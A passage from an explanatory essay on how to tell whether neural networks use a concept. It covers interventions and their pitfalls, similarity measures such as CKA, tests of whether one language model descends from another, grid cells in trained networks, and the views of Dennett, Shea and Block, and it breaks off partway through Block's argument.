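Extra items in the inventory usually lower the critic's estimate, which makes the simple sum less likely. The study's tests of food and water also come closer to the right form, because they check whether nearby water adds the most value when the agent is both thirsty and in poor health. It did in 82.25% of cases, and the figure for food was 83.24%.

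The diamond test used states from just before the agent collected a diamond, so the result concerns diamonds within immediate reach. Removing a diamond also meant replacing it with stone, which has some value of its own. All the main results come from a single trained agent.

The larger limitation is that the policy chooses the agent's moves, while the critic's estimates help to improve the policy during training. The two may have learned different things. The agent walked into lava and died in 69% of games, and the critic's estimate was negative just before 71.84% of those deaths, which is some sign of a connection between the critic's estimates and the agent's actions. Naderi and colleagues call such states "depressed", but a negative estimate is only a forecast that losses will outweigh gains. To find out whether the agent acts on what the critic has learned, someone could make the same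 changes to the game and record the policy's choices, for instance whether the agent approaches a diamond more often when it has the pickaxe.

### What each kind of intervention can show

Changing the input tests the whole route from the agent's senses to its actions. If an engineer repaints a red cube blue and the robot moves it to the other bin, colour affects the robot's behaviour. She doesn't need to know where or how the network stores colour. As long as the repainted cube is an ordinary object, the network also stays in states it could reach in normal operation.

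But repainting the cube changes every internal state that depends on its colour. The experiment can't show whether the units that the engineer labelled "red" contributed to the result, since other units might have produced it. Some concepts also have no visible feature to change. Nothing on a Sokoban board shows which way the agent will push a box next. Moving a wall may change the plan, but it also changes the puzzle. To replace the plan without changing the puzzle, Bush and colleagues had to change the network's internal state.

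An internal intervention tests a particular state, but the researcher must have identified that state correctly. It also provides little evidence about what normally puts the network in that state. If the engineer found the robot's "red" state using only the original trays, that state could still stand for "cube", even if overwriting it sends a red cube to bin B.

The engineer could combine the two kinds of intervention by repainting the cube blue and then restoring the state the network had when the cube was red. If the cube goes to bin A again, the effect of the paint depends on that state. If it still goes to bin B, colour must also affect the arm by some other route.

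### States that the network never reaches

Internal interventions may push a network into a condition that never arises in normal use, and its behaviour there may reveal little about how it usually works. When Bush and colleagues multiplied the added weights by different amounts, small multipliers had little effect and large ones made the interventions fail. They attribute the failures to the network leaving its normal range.

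A more worrying possibility is an intervention that succeeds for the wrong reason. Suppose the sorting robot sorts by position and has three internal units:

- u₁ is 1 for red pieces and 0 for blue ones, and has no effect on the arm.
- u₂ is always 0.
- u₃ is 1 for the left half of the tray and 0 for the right half.

The arm chooses bin A whenever u₃ + 2u₂ is greater than 0.5. In normal use u₂ is 0, so the choice depends only on position. A probe that reads u₁ + u₂ will still predict colour perfectly.

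Now an engineer takes a blue ball from the right half of the tray and raises the probe's reading from 0 to 1, the value for red, by adding 0.5 to both u₁ and u₂. The arm's total becomes 1 and the ball goes in bin A. Repainting the ball would not change where it went, even though the probe and the intervention both seem to show that the robot uses colour. The intervention worked by activating u₂, which is otherwise inactive.

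In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned that interventions on real networks could activate dormant pathways like this one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes the reply from Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, who argued that an explanation found this way can still be useful because it lets people predict and control what the network does. That is a reasonable answer for someone who wants to steer a robot, but it doesn't help determine whether the robot uses colour, and the robot in the example does not.

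The engineer can check by comparing the altered state with states recorded during normal use, which would show that u₂ is never 0.5. She can also change only the units that vary with colour, or repaint the ball.

The Sokoban results are hard to explain by a dormant pathway. The decoded plans predicted the agent's behaviour without any intervention, and adding part of a plan let the agent solve levels it had been failing. Activating an unrelated pathway might well make an agent behave oddly, but would be unlikely to make it better at the puzzle.

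### Backup pathways

An agent may use a concept even if an intervention on it has no effect, because the network may encode the same information in several places. For example, if either of two colour units can make a sorting robot send a piece to bin A, the piece will still go there when one unit is switched off, even though the robot relies on colour every time.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) warns that ablating a single direction, which removes whatever information a network encodes along it, does not test whether the network needs a concept. After removing one direction, a researcher can train a new probe on what remains. If the new probe still predicts colour better than its controls do, the network also encodes colour elsewhere, and unchanged behaviour is not evidence that colour is irrelevant. If the probe does no better than its controls and the robot still sorts perfectly, there is much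 stronger evidence that the robot does not use the encoded colour.

Even then, some colour information may remain that the probe cannot read. A more flexible probe can help find it, if that probe has its own controls. Removing many directions, on the other hand, might make the robot fail at sorting for reasons unrelated to colour. To test for this, the engineer can check whether the robot still does other things well, such as gripping pieces without dropping them.

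Backups may also explain why some of Bush and colleagues' interventions failed. The agent encoded its plan in all three layers and kept updating it, so the network could have restored the old route from elsewhere. Although the success rate was 56.2%, the agent may therefore still have used the plan in the other 43.8% of cases.

### Several explanations for one network

An intervention may also support several accounts of the same network. Méloux and colleagues tested this on networks small enough that the researchers could list the possible explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could do this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1, or it could check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second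 is.

They began with a common strategy, which is to find a part of the network, called a circuit, that does the task by itself, and then interpret its units. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. Each had an average of 535.8 interpretations consistent with its activity, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

The other strategy is to start with an algorithm and look for its steps in the network. To test a match, researchers run the network on one input, replace part of its internal state with the same part from a run on another input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is called the interchange intervention accuracy. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms and found 159 ways to match them to the network with perfect accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

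Bigger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced this number, but only up to about four functions. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

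Méloux and colleagues mention several responses. Researchers could prefer the simplest explanation, but in these experiments simplicity didn't single one out. They could require an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. Or they could accept that several explanations may be equally good for prediction and control, much as physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that give the same results. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large models may behave differently from their toy networks, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why.

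Their results are a bigger problem for claims about a network's exact algorithm than for claims that it uses a particular concept. Thousands of explanations of the sorting robot might differ on which units combine colour with other information, yet all include a step that depends on colour. In that case, the engineer can conclude that the robot uses colour without choosing among them. If some explanations include colour and others include only shape, the engineer needs more tests, starting with a red ball.

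### When the translation does the work

Matching an algorithm to a network requires a translation between the algorithm's steps and the network's internal states. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if this translation can be as complicated as we like, almost any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that does the task. The proof's main assumptions are that each layer preserves all the information about the input and can produce every possible output.

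The reason is roughly that a complicated enough translation can carry out the algorithm itself, whatever the network is doing. If every input leads to a different internal state, the translation can recover the input from the state, compute what the algorithm would do with it, and select a new state that makes the network give the required answer.

Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They used sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". With a complicated translation, they matched an algorithm for this task almost perfectly to untrained language models with random weights. Linear translations came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model. As Hewitt and Liang found with probes, a powerful enough tool can do the task itself.

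Allowing only linear translations avoids the problem, but networks don't have to encode everything linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* mentions small networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols and stored them in a clearly non-linear way. A linear method could miss a concept that such a network uses.

The same paper accepts that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that can be matched to it. It compares Sutter and colleagues' theorem to the proofs that competent agents must contain world models, which also allow the match to be arbitrarily complicated. But it argues that a good explanation has to predict what a system will do in new cases. Suppose we explain a child's ability to tell whether two shapes match, and whether two faces have the same expression, by saying that she represents sameness. Once she can tell an arrow pointing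 up from one pointing down, she should also be able to tell whether two arrows point the same way. If she can't, her internal state represents at best sameness among shapes and faces.

Sutter and colleagues' own results support this requirement. A complicated translation they tested succeeded on new sentences with familiar names but failed on sentences with names it hadn't been trained on, so the new cases have to differ from the training cases in a way that matters. For the sorting robot, red cones would be a much better test than a thousand more red cubes.

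### Enough evidence for use

*Representation in large language models* (2025) disputes that a representation must be able to misrepresent, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation alone explains a system's success or failure. Mistakes are useful evidence whether or not this requirement holds. If a red reflection on a blue ball makes the robot put the ball in bin A, the robot has acted on the encoded colour without an experimenter intervening.

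It would be reasonable to say that the robot uses the concept "red" if an engineer had all of these results:

- A simple probe predicts colour in cases where colour, shape and position come apart, and does clearly better than control probes.
- Repainting a piece changes which bin it goes in, while changing its shape or slot doesn't.
- Replacing the encoded colour with a value recorded from another piece has the same effect as repainting. Random changes of the same size don't, and the rest of the robot's behaviour stays normal.
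- The same replacement works on kinds of object that played no part in finding the encoded colour.

If the researcher removes every copy of the colour information she can find, the robot should also become unable to sort by colour. This result would show that the robot depends on the information, but it is hard to obtain cleanly, and a robot can use colour without depending on it. For example, a robot might normally use colour but fall back on shape when it loses colour.

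The Sokoban agent meets most of this standard. Its mistakes also match its decoded plans. In the levels with the longest corridors, the decoded plan was at first to push the nearer box straight onto the target, and the agent did this when it had no extra time. The main weaknesses in the evidence are the noisy random controls and the lack of a test that removes the plans completely. The critic in Crafter has passed several tests on inputs, but nobody has shown that its estimates control what the agent does. The robots that reached for the ketchup when asked for the milk fail the second test, however accurate the probes are.

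## If two systems have similar internal structure, do their concepts share an origin?

Suppose two companies each sell a sorting robot, and an engineer has shown that both robots use the concept "red". She then finds that their networks arrange the pieces in much the same way internally. The second company may have copied the first one's network, but the similarity has at least five possible causes:

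- One network descends from the other, or both descend from a third, because someone copied a network's weights and trained the copy further.
- The networks trained on the same data, such as the same recordings of trays.
- They learned the same task in similar surroundings, where grouping pieces by colour works well.
- They share an architecture that favours such groupings.
- The measurement gives high scores even to networks that have little in common.

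More than one of these explanations can be true. Braun and colleagues proved that doing the same task doesn't guarantee similar internal states, so a real similarity needs an explanation beyond the shared task.

Biologists call structures homologous if they come from a common ancestor, like a bat's wing and a whale's flipper, and analogous if they arose separately but do similar jobs, like the wings of bats and butterflies. The wings of bats and birds are homologous as forelimbs but analogous as wings, because the animals' common ancestor had forelimbs but couldn't fly. Similarly, two robots could descend from one network but learn "red" separately afterwards.

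### Measuring similarity with CKA

Many researchers compare networks by centred kernel alignment, or CKA. It starts from each network's similarity matrix, the grid of dot products between its internal states. Let K and L be two networks' matrices for the same n inputs. Centring a matrix means subtracting each row's and each column's average and adding back the overall average. CKA multiplies the matching entries of the two centred matrices, adds up the results, and divides by the matrices' sizes so that a perfect match scores 1:

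CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √( HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L) )

HSIC(K, L) = tr(KCLC) / (n − 1)²

C is the centring matrix, and tr adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. HSIC stands for the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, which measures how strongly two sets of data depend on each other.

CKA is meaningless with too few inputs. With only two, it equals 1 whenever each network gives them different states, because a centred matrix for two inputs has only one possible pattern.

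A milder version of this problem affects real studies. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, generated two unrelated sets of random vectors, each with 200 inputs and 8,192 numbers per input, and got a CKA of 0.976. Random vectors this long are nearly at right angles to one another. Both similarity matrices therefore look alike, with large entries on the diagonal, where each input is compared with itself, and small ones elsewhere. For n random vectors of length d, CKA is about d/(d + n), and 8,192/8,392 is 0.976. A corrected version of CKA, which leaves out the diagonals, gave 0.001.

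### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as neural networks grow more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some networks learn from images and others from text. If it is true, common ancestry can't be the general explanation for similar representations, since an image model and a language model usually have no common ancestor. The most likely cause would be that the images and text depict the same world.

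Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, retested the evidence with 1,024 images and their captions. They compared 204 pairs, each with one vision model and one language model. Earlier researchers had compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and reported the highest score. This favours large models because their wider layers raise the CKA score expected by chance, and their additional layers give more comparisons from which to pick the highest score.

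To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues calibrated the scores:

1. Find the highest score, s, over all pairs of layers.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each image has a random one, and find the highest score again.
3. Repeat the shuffling many times, and find the threshold τ that only about 5% of the results exceed.
4. Replace s with (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or with 0 if s is below τ.

A raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.5 if the threshold is 0.2, but only 0.2 if the threshold is 0.5.

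Before calibration, CKA with the vision models rose steadily with the language models' ability, with a correlation of 0.86. Calibration reduced this to 0.45, and Gröger and colleagues concluded that most of the apparent convergence came from the models' size. But the correlation between ability and agreement on nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85 after calibration. This measure takes the ten items closest to each item in one model and counts how many are also among the ten closest in the other. About 1% would be by chance. Because the models agreed on which items were neighbours but not on how far apart they were, Gröger and colleagues proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge only on local neighbourhoods.

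A follow-up, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026), disputed the word "local". It points out that the neighbour test ignores distances whereas CKA depends on them, so the two tests differ in more than scale. It adds a global test that also ignores distances. The test connects all 1,024 items in each model with the shortest possible network of links, a minimum spanning tree, then counts the links that two models' trees share. All 204 pairs of models shared more links than chance would predict, and more capable models generally shared more.

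You and colleagues then gave each shared link a weight that depends on how closely the two models agree about its length:

weight = exp( −|ln(d₁/d₂)| / τ )

where d₁ and d₂ are the link's rescaled lengths in the two models and τ now sets how strict the test is. If the lengths differ by 10%, the link counts for 0.91 when τ is 1, 0.39 when τ is 0.1, and almost nothing when τ is 0.01. At those three settings, agreement on neighbours fell to 86%, 39% and 6% of its original level, and agreement on trees fell to 83%, 35% and 6%. Some decline was inevitable, because a stricter test gives lower weights. More tellingly, the advantage of larger models also shrank.

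In October, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) questioned both results in *From Plato to Aristotle*. Every minimum spanning tree contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of the links the models shared. The supposedly global test was therefore mostly a nearest-neighbour test. They also found that calibrating the highest score over all layers can remove a trend in CKA. When they compared fixed layers instead, calibrated CKA still showed a trend with language model size. Whether models converge globally is therefore still open.

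All three teams accept that models agree on neighbours more than chance would predict. This is good evidence that separately trained networks can learn to group things alike. It doesn't establish that the world itself causes the agreement, because people chose what to photograph and what to write, and their habits affect both kinds of data. Some of the vision models in these studies were also trained on captioned images, so they had learned partly from text.

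### Testing for descent

Companies that release a model's weights have a practical reason to ask whether another model derives from theirs, since someone may modify the original, breach its licence and present it as new. REEF, a method for detecting this, compares two models' internal states on 200 questions and treats a similarity score (CKA) below 0.5 as a sign that they are unrelated.

Tang and colleagues tested whether CKA can support such a judgment. They used seven language models, including Llama 3.1, Mistral and three of Alibaba's Qwen models, none of which derives from another. They recorded each model's internal state at the end of 200 questions and calculated the corrected CKA. Then they replaced all the weights with random ones and repeated the comparison. In a third test, they compared the original and instruction-tuned versions of all seven models, 14 in total, at one layer,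 as REEF does.

| Comparison | Average corrected CKA |
|---|---|
| Unrelated random vectors | 0.001 |
| Seven models with random weights | 0.46 |
| Seven unrelated trained models | 0.69 |
| Unrelated pairs among the 14 models, layer 18 | 0.646 |
| Original and tuned versions of one model, layer 18 | 0.801 |

Networks with random weights have learned nothing, so their score of 0.46 must come from their shared architecture and from the questions. For example, two questions that share many words will probably produce similar states in any network of this kind. Training added 0.23 on average. All seven models had learned to predict text, much of it probably the same text, so the comparison can't separate the effect of shared data from the effect of a shared task.

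Every pair of unrelated trained models scored at least 0.61, well above REEF's threshold. Related pairs scored higher on average, but the two groups overlapped. The original Qwen3-1.7b scored 0.674 with its own tuned version and 0.685 with Qwen2.5-7b, which it doesn't descend from, though the two come from the same company and may share much of their training data. A score of about 0.68 therefore barely changes the odds that one model descends from another.

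Tang and colleagues propose comparing models by how their internal state changes from layer to layer. Their method records how much each layer changes the state, how that change differs between neighbouring layers, and how far the state has moved from its starting point. When they plotted 56 models from seven families, models from different families generally followed different paths, and modified models stayed close to their originals. They report that the method reliably distinguishes related from unrelated models, even after fine-tuning or pruning.

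The weights offer more direct evidence of a shared origin. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, use the fact that the order of a layer's hidden units is arbitrary. Random starting weights make every order equally likely, and ordinary training doesn't reorder the units. If two models started from separate random weights, unit 5 in one is no more likely to resemble unit 5 in the other than to resemble any other unit. The test matches units across the two models by similarity and checks whether the matched units are in the same order in both. Even with only ten units, rather than the thousands in a real layer, the chance of a perfect match between independent models is 1 in 10!, or about 1 in 3.6 million.

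They applied their tests to 21 models with the same architecture, which make 210 pairs. In 69 pairs the models weren't independent, and the tests identified all of them. The tests detected the connection even when developers had copied a model from Llama 2 and then trained it on another 750 billion tokens, or pieces of text. The tests work for the same reason that identical spelling mistakes are better evidence of copying than identical correct answers. A shared task might lead two networks to the same useful grouping, but nothing about the task would make matching units appear in the same order.

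Someone could defeat this test by shuffling the units, which doesn't change the model's behaviour. A second test by Zhu and colleagues matches the units before comparing them. It doesn't give exact probabilities, but it can trace individual layers. For instance, it identified which layers of Llama 3.1-8B the developers had used to make a smaller model.

Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent if their starting weights were independent, even if they trained on the same data or one learned to imitate the other's outputs. A robot that learned "red" by imitating another robot would therefore count as independent, although its concept came from that robot. A common ancestor doesn't necessarily explain a shared concept either. Two robots may descend from a network that sorted by shape and then learn about colour separately. Zhu and colleagues' tests would correctly detect the common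 ancestor, but "red" wouldn't have come from it.

### Features in untrained networks

Researchers also compare networks by looking for individual features in them. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activity from a large set of components, of which only a few are active at a time. Researchers hope that each component corresponds to one concept. To check this, they have a language model read passages in which a component is active and write an explanation, such as "days of the week". A language model then uses the explanation to judge which of the words marked in other passages activated the component. The more accurate its judgements, the higher the explanation's score.

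In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tried this on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of them with random weights. In the largest model, explanations scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained network. The gap was wider in the smallest models. As a control, they fed a trained network random noise instead of a consistent code for each word, and the scores fell almost to chance.

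The random networks' components usually responded to one particular word or a few. Such a component is easy to explain, but it may only reflect the fact that the word enters the network in the same form each time. The trained networks differed in how widely their components' activity was spread over different words. Heap and colleagues measured this by entropy:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of a component's activity that falls on word i. The entropy is 0 bits if all the activity falls on one word, and 3 bits if it is spread evenly over eight. In trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer, which suggests that later layers respond to something more abstract than individual words. In random networks it usually stayed low. High entropy isn't proof of a concept, however, because the network that received noise had high entropy at every layer.

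Two models can each have a component for the word "Tuesday" without either having learned anything about Tuesdays. A shared component that responds to many ways of referring to that day would be better evidence of learning, though it wouldn't show whether the similarity came from shared data, a shared task or descent. The result may also be particular to language. Heap and colleagues mention an earlier study of chess, in which sparse autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in ones with random weights.

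### Grid cells and the effect of a shared task

The longest dispute about whether a shared task produces shared representations concerns grid cells. These neurons are in the entorhinal cortex, a region of the mammalian brain, and fire when the animal is at any point of a triangular lattice across the floor. They belong to modules, each with its own lattice spacing. The entorhinal cortex is connected to the hippocampus, which contains place cells that fire at one or a few spots.

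Several teams trained networks on path integration, which means tracking one's position from one's own movements, and found units that behaved like grid cells. They concluded that path integration gives rise to grid cells, which would make the units in these networks analogous to the grid cells in brains.

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained more than 11,000 networks to track a position in a simulated arena 2.2 metres square. They counted a network as possibly having grid cells if even one unit scored above a threshold. Most networks learned to find their position to within 10 centimetres, but few developed grid cells.

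Whether grids appeared depended mainly on the format in which the researchers trained the network to output its position. Grids never emerged when the output was coordinates, or when it was the activity of artificial place cells with simple bell-shaped responses. They could emerge when each artificial place cell also had a surrounding ring of inhibition.

A formula from older, hand-built models of grid cells helps to explain why. In those models, neurons excite their near neighbours and inhibit more distant ones. How strongly this favours a pattern that repeats with spatial frequency k depends on

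f(k) = α_E σ_E exp(−σ_E²k²/2) − α_I σ_I exp(−σ_I²k²/2)

where α_E and σ_E are the strength and width of the excitation, and α_I and σ_I are those of the inhibition. Without inhibition, f is largest at k = 0, which means uniform activity. With α_E = 1, σ_E = 1, α_I = 0.5 and σ_I = 2, f is 0 at k = 0 and largest near k = 0.96, so a pattern with a definite spacing grows fastest. Something similar happens in the trained networks, where the correlations between the artificial place cells take the place of the connections between neurons.

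Schaeffer and colleagues argued that researchers had in effect built in the grids they then discovered by choosing place cells with inhibitory rings. Real place cells have no such rings, vary in size, and often fire in several places. When the artificial place cells varied in these ways too, the networks tracked their position just as accurately but developed no grid cells. Even under favourable conditions, the networks usually produced a single module, whose spacing depended on the width the researchers had chosen for the place cells.

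These networks had nevertheless predicted the activity of neurons in a mouse's entorhinal cortex almost as well as recordings from other mice did. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that this match is another artefact of measurement. The comparison used linear regression, and networks whose activity varied along more dimensions tended to score higher, perhaps only because they gave the regression more independent signals to combine.

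Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, who had proposed the inhibitory rings, disagreed. Their paper *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* explains the lattices by the mathematics of pattern formation and the fact that firing rates can't be negative. Their reply to the critics, *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022), argues that grid cells emerge robustly in exactly the conditions where this theory predicts them. Schaeffer's team responded with two more papers in 2023. *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* concludes that grid cells in brains probably have a different origin from those in trained networks. *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* maintains that networks almost never develop grids unless researchers insert them separately.

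Both sides therefore accept that path integration alone isn't enough to produce grids. A theory that correctly predicts when a network will develop grids can still be wrong about the brain if the brain doesn't meet the theory's conditions. The evidence from real place cells favours the critics on whether it does.

It doesn't follow that a shared task has nothing to do with grid cells. Dorrell, Latham and colleagues (2022), in *Actionable Neural Representations*, derived them without any artificial place cells. They required each movement to change the internal state in the same way wherever the animal starts:

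g(x + Δx) = T(Δx) g(x)

Here g(x) is the pattern of activity at position x, and T(Δx) is a matrix that depends only on the movement Δx. They also required that different positions have clearly different patterns and that firing rates be bounded and never negative. The best solution was several modules of hexagonal grid cells. A shared problem is therefore a plausible cause of similar structure, provided that the problem includes the limits on what neurons can do.

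Grid-like activity may not require path integration. Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, found it in a network that located itself from single images and had no memory of its movements. In a separate path-integrating network, the grid was hexagonal or square depending on how quickly and smoothly the network learned. A review, *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), concludes that models that only have to encode position efficiently produce hexagonal grids whose axes point in different directions, and that adding path integration aligns the axes.

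The most recent model gives the network no information about its position. Wang, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, trained a network to predict what it would sense next from incomplete observations and its own movements. In its main run, the network developed 58 grid-like units and 307 place-like ones. As in most real neurons, each unit's outgoing connections had to be all excitatory or all inhibitory. When Wang and colleagues removed this restriction, the number of grid-like units fell to 3, which suggests that architecture matters as well as the task. However, ten runs of the unaltered model averaged 30 grid-like units with a standard deviation of 19, so the drop is less striking than it looks.

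The same grids have emerged in networks trained on several tasks, and training on a single task has produced different solutions. So even a perfect match between a network and a brain wouldn't show which task shaped the brain.

### Changing a system's history

A concept's origin is a cause, so the best way to establish it is to change the suspected cause and see whether the concept still appears. This means intervening on the system's history instead of its internal state.

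| Suspected cause of a similarity | What to change | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Shuffle which inputs correspond in the two systems | The score stays high |
| Architecture | Keep the design but randomise the weights | The similarity remains |
| Training data | Retrain without the relevant examples | The similarity disappears |
| Task | Retrain on the same data with a different objective | The similarity disappears |
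| Descent | Retrain from new random weights | The similarity disappears |

In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind on the effects of a forgotten language. Children adopted abroad often lose their first language completely, yet as adults they relearn its sounds faster than other people learn them. The usual explanation is that the brain is especially adaptable early in life. Plantinga and colleagues tested whether ordinary learning could leave the same traces in speech-recognition networks, whose capacity to learn they could hold constant.

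In the main example, "adoptee" networks learned German for 8,400 training updates and then switched abruptly to French. Comparison networks learned either French alone or English before French. Because English is related to German, the English-first networks could show whether any benefit came from German itself or from early experience of a similar language.

Within 4,000 updates of the switch, the adoptee networks' accuracy in German had fallen to 25.9%. The German decoder, which turns internal states into text, did almost as well on shuffled audio (25.4%), so it was getting practically no information from those states. The adoptee networks' final accuracy in French was 93.6%, compared with 93.7% for networks that had learned only French. An observer comparing the two groups' French would have had no reason to suspect that the adoptee networks had ever learned German.

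Internally, the adoptee networks stayed slightly more similar to German networks than the French-only networks were. On a scale from 0% (the similarity between a French and a German network) to 100% (the similarity between two networks with the same language), this trace was 8.3%. But the networks that had started with English also had a trace, of 6.3%, and the margins of error overlapped. Internal similarity alone therefore couldn't show that German was the cause.

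Relearning could reveal that the adoptee networks had started with German. When Plantinga and colleagues taught all the networks German, the adoptees reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than the French-only networks and 12.8% fewer than those that had started with English. Neither of those groups had learned German before, so the adoptees' advantage must have come from their earlier German training.

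To locate the trace, the researchers swapped groups of layers between adoptee and French-only networks, retrained them briefly so the parts would work together, and taught them German again. Swapping the earliest layers reduced the adoptees' advantage most. These layers process sound before the network distinguishes between speech sounds, so the trace was probably sensitivity to acoustic patterns rather than concepts of German words.

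The study used one network design and three related languages, and its networks don't mature as children do. It shows that learning alone can produce such traces, but doesn't rule out that biology also contributes in people. The study also required training many small networks from scratch. Few people can afford to do that with a large language model, and nobody can rerun the evolution of the entorhinal cortex.

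The engineer with the two sorting robots is in a better position because she can train the first company's design on the same trays from new random weights. If the new network internally arranges the pieces much as the second company's robot does, the similarity between the two companies' robots is poor evidence of copying. Comparing the order of the two robots' hidden units would be a better test of whether the second company copied the weights.

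## Is there a fact about which concept an agent uses?

An engineer who has tested a sorting robot, altered its internal states and traced its history may still not know whether to say it has the concept "red". She may need more evidence. But some philosophers think there is sometimes nothing more to find out, and others think even a complete record of the robot's behaviour would leave out the facts that matter most.

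### Dennett's intentional stance

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett made the best-known case for settling such questions by behaviour. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) distinguishes three ways to predict what a system will do. From the physical stance, we use its material make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed, as most people do with an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly.

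In Dennett's view, a system believes something if the most predictive interpretation of its behaviour includes that belief, and there is nothing more to believing than this. He wrote mainly about beliefs, but the same approach to concepts implies that the robot has the concept "red" if the best way to predict its sorting is to attribute that concept to it. The attribution must improve our predictions. Supposing that a lectern wants to stay where it is doesn't meet this requirement, because we could already predict that it would stay there.

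Dennett argued that beliefs, on this view, are more than a convenience for people who can't do the physics. He imagined Martians who can predict every human movement from the behaviour of particles. They could calculate exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move as he orders 500 shares in General Motors. But countless other movements, or another broker's, would have affected the market in the same way, and Martians who didn't notice this would have missed something real.

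Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, made the idea more precise by counting a pattern in data as real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every item. His example was a set of printed strips, each with 900 black or white dots. A full list of the dots in one strip takes 900 bits. If the strip shows five black bars with a few stray dots, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer bits. With enough stray dots, the list of exceptions becomes so long that this description is no shorter than the full list.

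The robot's thousand trays held 8,000 pieces, so a full list of its choices between two bins takes 8,000 bits. For someone who knows what was on the trays, "red pieces go in A" replaces the whole list. If the robot broke this rule at random 5% of the time, the rule and its exceptions would take about 2,300 bits. But "cubes go in A" shortens the list by as much. To choose between the two rules, Dennett would need to know what the robot would do with a red ball, which also counts as behaviour in the relevant sense.

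Two interpretations might fit an agent's behaviour equally well even after every possible test. Suppose a robot sorts red balls and blue cubes by colour half the time and by shape the other half, in no discernible order. Dennett held that in such cases, including self-deception, there may be no fact about exactly what the agent believes.

Dennett thought that ties between radically different interpretations of a complex agent were a negligible problem in practice. A thermostat's internal states could control a boiler, a water tank or a train equally well, so it has no concept of heat. If engineers gave it eyes, ears, some geography and the ability to buy its own fuel, it would become harder to find another job that its internal states could do. Dennett borrowed a comparison with codes from the computer scientist John McCarthy. The longer a coded message is, the less likely it is that two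 unrelated decipherings both make sense. Eventually only one interpretation of the agent is workable, though Dennett added that this is true only in practice, not in principle.

### Shea's realism

Realists hold that representations are internal states that an agent calculates with, and that behaviour is only evidence of them. Shea, in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* (2026), contrasts this with instrumentalism, the view that to represent something is to display a certain pattern of behaviour. If realists are right, two robots could behave alike in every situation and still have different concepts, much as a two-state machine and a four-state machine can run the same lamp.

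The strongest reason to be a realist is that internal states explain how a system does what it does. *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks* (Shea, 2021) describes two ways to produce the same answers. A basic deep network learns many direct responses, such as "train" to one group of images and "cherry" to another. Its past training is implicit in its weights, and adjusting them to teach it a new response can destroy old ones. Other systems also keep a separate record of each situation they have met, and choose an action by averaging the outcomes of the most similar ones.

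Shea also distinguishes processing that depends on what a particular input is about from processing that applies the same principle to any input. To recognise a red cube, a robot needs learned links between certain images and "red". But if all pieces of one kind belong in bin A, the robot can infer that a particular piece of that kind belongs there too, using a rule that works for any kind of piece. Shea argues that human concepts are involved in both sorts of processing and connect them.

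Suppose two robots sort pieces identically today, one through direct responses and the other by consulting stored episodes. A realist who knows this will expect them to behave differently after someone teaches them to put green pieces in a third bin, because the robot with direct responses is more likely to forget what it learned about red and blue. This makes realism useful, but it doesn't refute Dennett, who could count what a robot would do after more training as part of its behaviour. To refute him, a realist needs two systems that would never behave differently, even after more training.

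### Block's lookup machine

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), described such a case. His target was the view that intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone says. By "intelligence" he meant having thought or reason at all. His argument has six steps:

1. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour.
2. A large and clever team could in principle list every conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible.
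3. A simple machine could store the list. Each time a person types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with everything typed so far, picks one at random and prints its next line.
4. This machine can reply sensibly to anything a person types within the hour.
5. The machine has no intelligence.
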